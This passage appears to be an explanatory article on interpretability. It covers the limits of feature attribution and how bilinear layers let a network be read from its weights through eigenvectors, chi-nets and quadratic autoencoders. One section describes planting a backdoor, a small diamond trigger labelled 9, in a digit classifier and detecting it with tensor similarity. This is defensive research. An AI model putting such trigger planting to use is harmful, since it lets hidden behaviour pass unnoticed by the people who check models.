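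The theorem concerns the worst case over all models of a type, and training may rarely produce models like the second one in the table. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average, in calculations with simple polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard data sets. They also cite a study of clinical trials that made the mistake in practice, taking Shapley values near zero as a sign that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the result.

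They advise defining the question precisely and then testing the model directly. To find out whether a higher credit score helps, one can raise the score in steps and record each output. For infinitely small changes, the ordinary gradient is enough. Repeated queries take more computation than one attribution, and their results apply only to the question being tested.

Neither theorem covers what happens when someone retrains the network. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete if equally good models rank the inputs differently. The networks that read two always-equal thermometers are an example. If a ranking is faithful to each of these networks, it must change with the weights that training happens to produce. To stay the same, it must either be wrong about some of the networks or leave the thermometers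 unranked.

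## Nonlinear layers that can still be read from their weights

Freezing the nonlinear parts of a network gives a matrix that holds for one input. A bilinear layer is nonlinear too, but each of its outputs has a matrix that holds for every input. The layer has no activation function. Each hidden unit multiplies two linear functions of the input,

(w·x) × (v·x)

where w and v are lists of trained weights, and a final matrix turns these products into the outputs. Noam Shazeer found in 2020 that such layers work well in language models. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, then proposed them for interpretability, because linear operations on a three-way table of weights describe them exactly.

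### One fixed matrix for each output

With two inputs, multiplying out the product gives

(w1x1 + w2x2)(v1x1 + v2x2) = w1v1 x1² + (w1v2 + w2v1) x1x2 + w2v2 x2²

Every term is a fixed number times a product of two inputs, so a square matrix Q can hold all the numbers. Since x1x2 and x2x1 are the same product, we can split its number equally between two entries, which makes Q symmetric:

q_ij = (w_i v_j + w_j v_i) / 2

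The unit's value is then the sum of q_ij × x_i × x_j over all i and j, or xᵀQx for short. If an output adds up several units, its Q is the sum of their matrices, each multiplied by its unit's outgoing weight.

Exclusive-or needs only one unit, with w = v = (1, −1), which computes (x1 − x2)². Its Q is:

| | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | −1 |
| x2 | −1 | 1 |

Each input that equals 1 adds 1 through its diagonal entry. When both inputs are 1, the two off-diagonal entries together subtract 2, so the total is 0. One matrix covers all inputs here, whereas the ReLU version switched between two.

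Each entry of Q belongs to a pair of inputs, so it doesn't give the effect of a single input. Changing the input by d changes the output by

2dᵀQx + dᵀQd

and the first term depends on the starting point x. In the example, raising x2 from 0 to 1 adds 1 if x1 is 0 but subtracts 1 if x1 is 1.

A layer without offsets also gives the same output for x and −x. Adding an input that always equals 1 removes this restriction, because products with the constant add linear terms and a fixed offset.

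### Reading the matrix through its eigenvectors

For 784 pixels, Q has 307,720 different entries, too many to read. Its eigenvectors, the perpendicular patterns u_k, and their eigenvalues λ_k often give a shorter description:

xᵀQx = sum of λ_k (u_k·x)² over all k

No term mixes two patterns, so we can consider each one separately. Exclusive-or and the simple product x1 × x2 have the same two patterns with different eigenvalues:

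| Pattern | Eigenvalue for (x1 − x2)² | Eigenvalue for x1 × x2 |
|---|---|---|
| (0.71, −0.71), the difference | 2 | −0.5 |
| (0.71, 0.71), the sum | 0 | 0.5 |

Exclusive-or does not use the sum. In the product, a single active input contributes equally to both patterns. These contributions cancel, so the output is positive only if both inputs are active.

Because of the squaring, an image that matches either a pattern or its negative gives a large value, while an image that partly matches both gives a small one. To see what separates two outputs, we can subtract one Q from the other and find the eigenvectors of the difference.

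### Patterns in image classifiers

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, trained networks with one bilinear layer on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. Only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were clearly different from zero. For the digit 5, the two strongest positive patterns respond to the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two respond to the bottom of the digit. One kind of negative pattern responds to an upward curve at the top right, which counts against a 5. For the clothing images, many patterns respond to particular edges, such as the gap between trouser legs.

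Keeping only a handful of patterns per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. The strongest patterns were also similar from one training run to the next, with cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9. (A cosine similarity of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means perpendicular.)

When the network was trained without random noise on the images, some of the patterns concentrated on stray pixels near the edge, a sign of overfitting. Pearce and colleagues used these patterns to construct an attack from the weights alone. Adding a fixed mask to those edge pixels made the network misread digits more often than adding a random rearrangement of the same mask did. This is better evidence than the patterns' appearance because it shows that they can be used to predict how the network fails.

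In 2023, Stephen Casper set a challenge to work out the secret rule behind a classifier's labels. The rule labelled an image "yes" if it resembled one particular picture of a 1 or that picture's negative. Earlier solvers had needed the training data and a hint. In a bilinear network trained on the same task, a single eigenvalue dominated, and its eigenvector showed the picture. But the method could not be used on Casper's original network, and the rule suits it unusually well, because squaring an image's match to a pattern gives the same score to a picture and its negative.

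### Pairs of features in language models

The numbers inside a language model aren't labeled with meanings, so Pearce and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a list of these numbers as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features are easier to label than the original numbers. One can then write Q in terms of the features, so that each entry measures how strongly a pair of input features affects an output feature.

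A model with 33 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories, contains a mechanism for negation. One output feature promotes positive words when two input features are active together, one for a negation word such as "not" and one that promotes negative words such as "bad". Neither input feature has much effect alone. Two of the output feature's eigenvalues stand out, 0.62 and −0.66, which are nearly equal and opposite like those of x1 × x2. When the feature was active, values computed from the two corresponding eigenvectors alone had a correlation of 0.76 with its actual values.

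Pearce and colleagues say they picked this example by hand. They also examined many features in models with 162 million and 335 million parameters. For most features, two patterns gave a correlation above 0.75 when the feature was active. But the result depends heavily on the autoencoder. In one comparison, training it 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although the usual measures of the autoencoder's quality barely changed.

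### What happens with more layers

A second bilinear layer multiplies quadratic functions by one another, so its outputs are polynomials of degree four. Each further layer doubles the degree. For 784 pixels and no offsets, the number of coefficients per output grows as follows:

| Bilinear layers | Degree | Coefficients per output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 307,720 |
| 2 | 4 | About 16 billion |
| 3 | 8 | About 3.7 billion billion |

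The deeper polynomials have too many coefficients to list, but the layers' weights determine them all and are far fewer in number. Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) work directly with these weights in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*. They call a stack of bilinear layers a χ-net (chi-net). Their algorithm calculates which directions between two layers matter most to the whole network and removes the others.

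In a test on a three-layer network that classified photographed house-number digits with about 85% accuracy, removing about 70% of the directions did not reduce accuracy. By one measure, the network used only 2 to 13 directions at each point between layers, compared with the 83 to 229 estimated by analyzing each layer in isolation.

In the first two layers, products with the constant input made up about 90% of the weights by size. Since multiplying by a constant is linear, these layers behaved almost like a single matrix. Dooms and colleagues could therefore trace the last layer's patterns back to the pixels, where they resembled digits. The tracing is approximate because it leaves out the remaining products. A purely linear model was right only 23% of the time, so the nonlinear part was still essential.

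ReLU networks were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points more accurate than χ-nets at every depth from one to four layers, although the paper describes χ-nets as equal in accuracy to ordinary networks. Dooms and colleagues expect deeper networks to be harder to interpret because they may combine many layers in complicated ways.

### Comparing networks by their weights

Different weights can give a bilinear layer the same function. For example, the layer computes exclusive-or with either w = v = (1, −1) or w = v = (−1, 1). Comparing these weights entry by entry gives a similarity of −1, but the matrix Q is the same in both cases.

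*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) uses this to define tensor similarity, which measures how well two networks' outputs would agree on random inputs. It can be calculated from the weights without generating any inputs. For a single bilinear layer, the similarity is 1 exactly when one network's output is a positive multiple of the other's.

They tested it on a classifier for house-number digits with one bilinear layer. Partway through training, they added images with a small black diamond in the corner, all labelled as 9. The network learned to answer 9 in 96% of such cases, while its accuracy on ordinary images stayed high. For each kind of comparison, they subtracted the average similarity between saved versions from before and after the change from the average similarity between versions on the same side of it. A larger gap makes the change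 easier to detect:

| What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|
| Outputs on ordinary images | 0.09 |
| Weights, entry by entry | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity for all outputs | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity for the output 9 | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Tensor similarity detected the change without any images containing the diamond, and it identified the right output. But it needs an earlier version of the network for comparison, so it would not find a trigger in a single unfamiliar network. The largest model tested was a two-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, whose attention was also bilinear.

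For deeper networks, the calculation proceeds layer by layer and can fail to detect that two networks compute the same function. For example, one network might compute x1x2x3x4 as (x1x2)(x3x4) and another as (x1x3)(x2x4). Their outputs are always equal, but the calculation gives them a similarity of 0.

### Quadratic features in an existing model

Researchers can also use bilinear layers to study a model that has none. In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on the activations of the language model Qwen3.5-0.8B. Each of the 8,192 features has its own Q. A feature in an ordinary sparse autoencoder measures how far the activations point in one direction, while a quadratic feature can pick out a curved region such as an ellipsoid.

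The three versions differed in how many squared patterns each feature could combine. The first allowed only one, the second a few, and the third any number. The third reconstructed the model's activations best and the first worst, but the third's features were also the hardest to summarize. Most features in the second version needed no more than five dimensions. One responded to references to the United States, and another arranged uses of the word "drug" among common addictions such as coffee, smoking and alcohol.

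Individual features were not stable. When Dooms and colleagues changed only the strength of the sparsity penalty, the features matched by 15% to 50%, although the space they covered together matched by more than 90%. The autoencoder describes the numbers inside the model but not how the model's layers compute them. Dooms and colleagues did not test whether removing a feature changes what the model writes, leaving that to future work.

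### Where the weights stop being readable

Even a single bilinear layer needs one matrix per output, and together these matrices form a three-way table. In the children's-story model, a layer has 512 inputs, 512 outputs and 2,048 hidden units. Its table has about 67 million distinct entries, although only about 3 million trained weights determine them. As with a large single matrix, we have to choose which outputs or comparisons to examine.

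If no output has a known meaning, a singular value decomposition of the whole table can suggest combinations of outputs to examine. In an MNIST network, the strongest combination separated 1, 4 and 7, which have a prominent vertical line, from digits with a horizontal line, mainly 5. Pearce and colleagues found the weaker combinations harder to describe. For deeper models they rely on sparse autoencoders, which are trained on data, so the interpretation no longer comes from the weights alone.

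Eigenvectors, like the patterns of a singular value decomposition, must be perpendicular, so they need not match the concepts in a network. For example, the output x1² + (x1 + x2)² responds to x1 and to the sum of both inputs. Its Q has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and its eigenvectors are about (0.85, 0.53) and (0.53, −0.85), neither of which matches x1 or the sum. Pearce and colleagues expect this problem to be worst when many eigenvalues are large.

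Widely used language models also have activation functions in these layers. Many use SwiGLU, which multiplies two linear functions after applying Swish to one of them, so no fixed Q describes it. Pearce and colleagues' language models kept softmax attention, which is not a polynomial either, so their matrices describe individual layers and not the whole model. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026) lists interpretability among the field's least developed areas, and bilinear layers as one of only three substantive approaches to it.

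### The cost of removing the activation function

Proponents reply that developers could use bilinear layers from the start with little loss of performance. Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, trained language models with 500 million parameters and replaced both the usual layers and softmax attention. The changed model needed about 4% more data to reach the same loss, although Riggs's estimate, allowing for caveats, ranges from 15% worse to 10% better.

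Pearce and colleagues compared smaller models, and they also converted an existing one, TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters. Its Swish function is u × sigmoid(βu) with β = 1. At β = 0 the sigmoid is always one half, so the function is linear and the layer bilinear. They lowered β gradually and then continued training:

| Model | Comparison | Result for the bilinear version |
|---|---|---|
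| About 30 million parameters | SwiGLU, same amount of data | Loss of 1.337 against 1.321 |
| About 30 million parameters | SwiGLU, same training time | Loss of 1.337 against 1.336 |
| TinyLlama, converted | The same extra training without conversion | Loss about 0.05 higher, with the gap still shrinking |

Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, found a similarly small difference in a four-layer language model, with a loss of 1.907 for bilinear layers and 1.904 for SwiGLU. On clothing images, bilinear layers fell further behind, with 84.6% accuracy against 86.8%. Their own activation function, a compromise, reached 86.2%, and the strongest eigenvectors of the network using it had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with those of a bilinear network. But because the layer again contains an activation function,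 the eigenvectors no longer reproduce its output exactly.

These comparisons make a large loss of performance unlikely at the sizes tested, but they are weak evidence about much larger models. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues add that bilinear networks would be useful for testing ideas in interpretability research even if they never performed as well as standard ones. Researchers could check a method against exact calculations on a bilinear network, though they would still have to test whether it works on a SwiGLU model.
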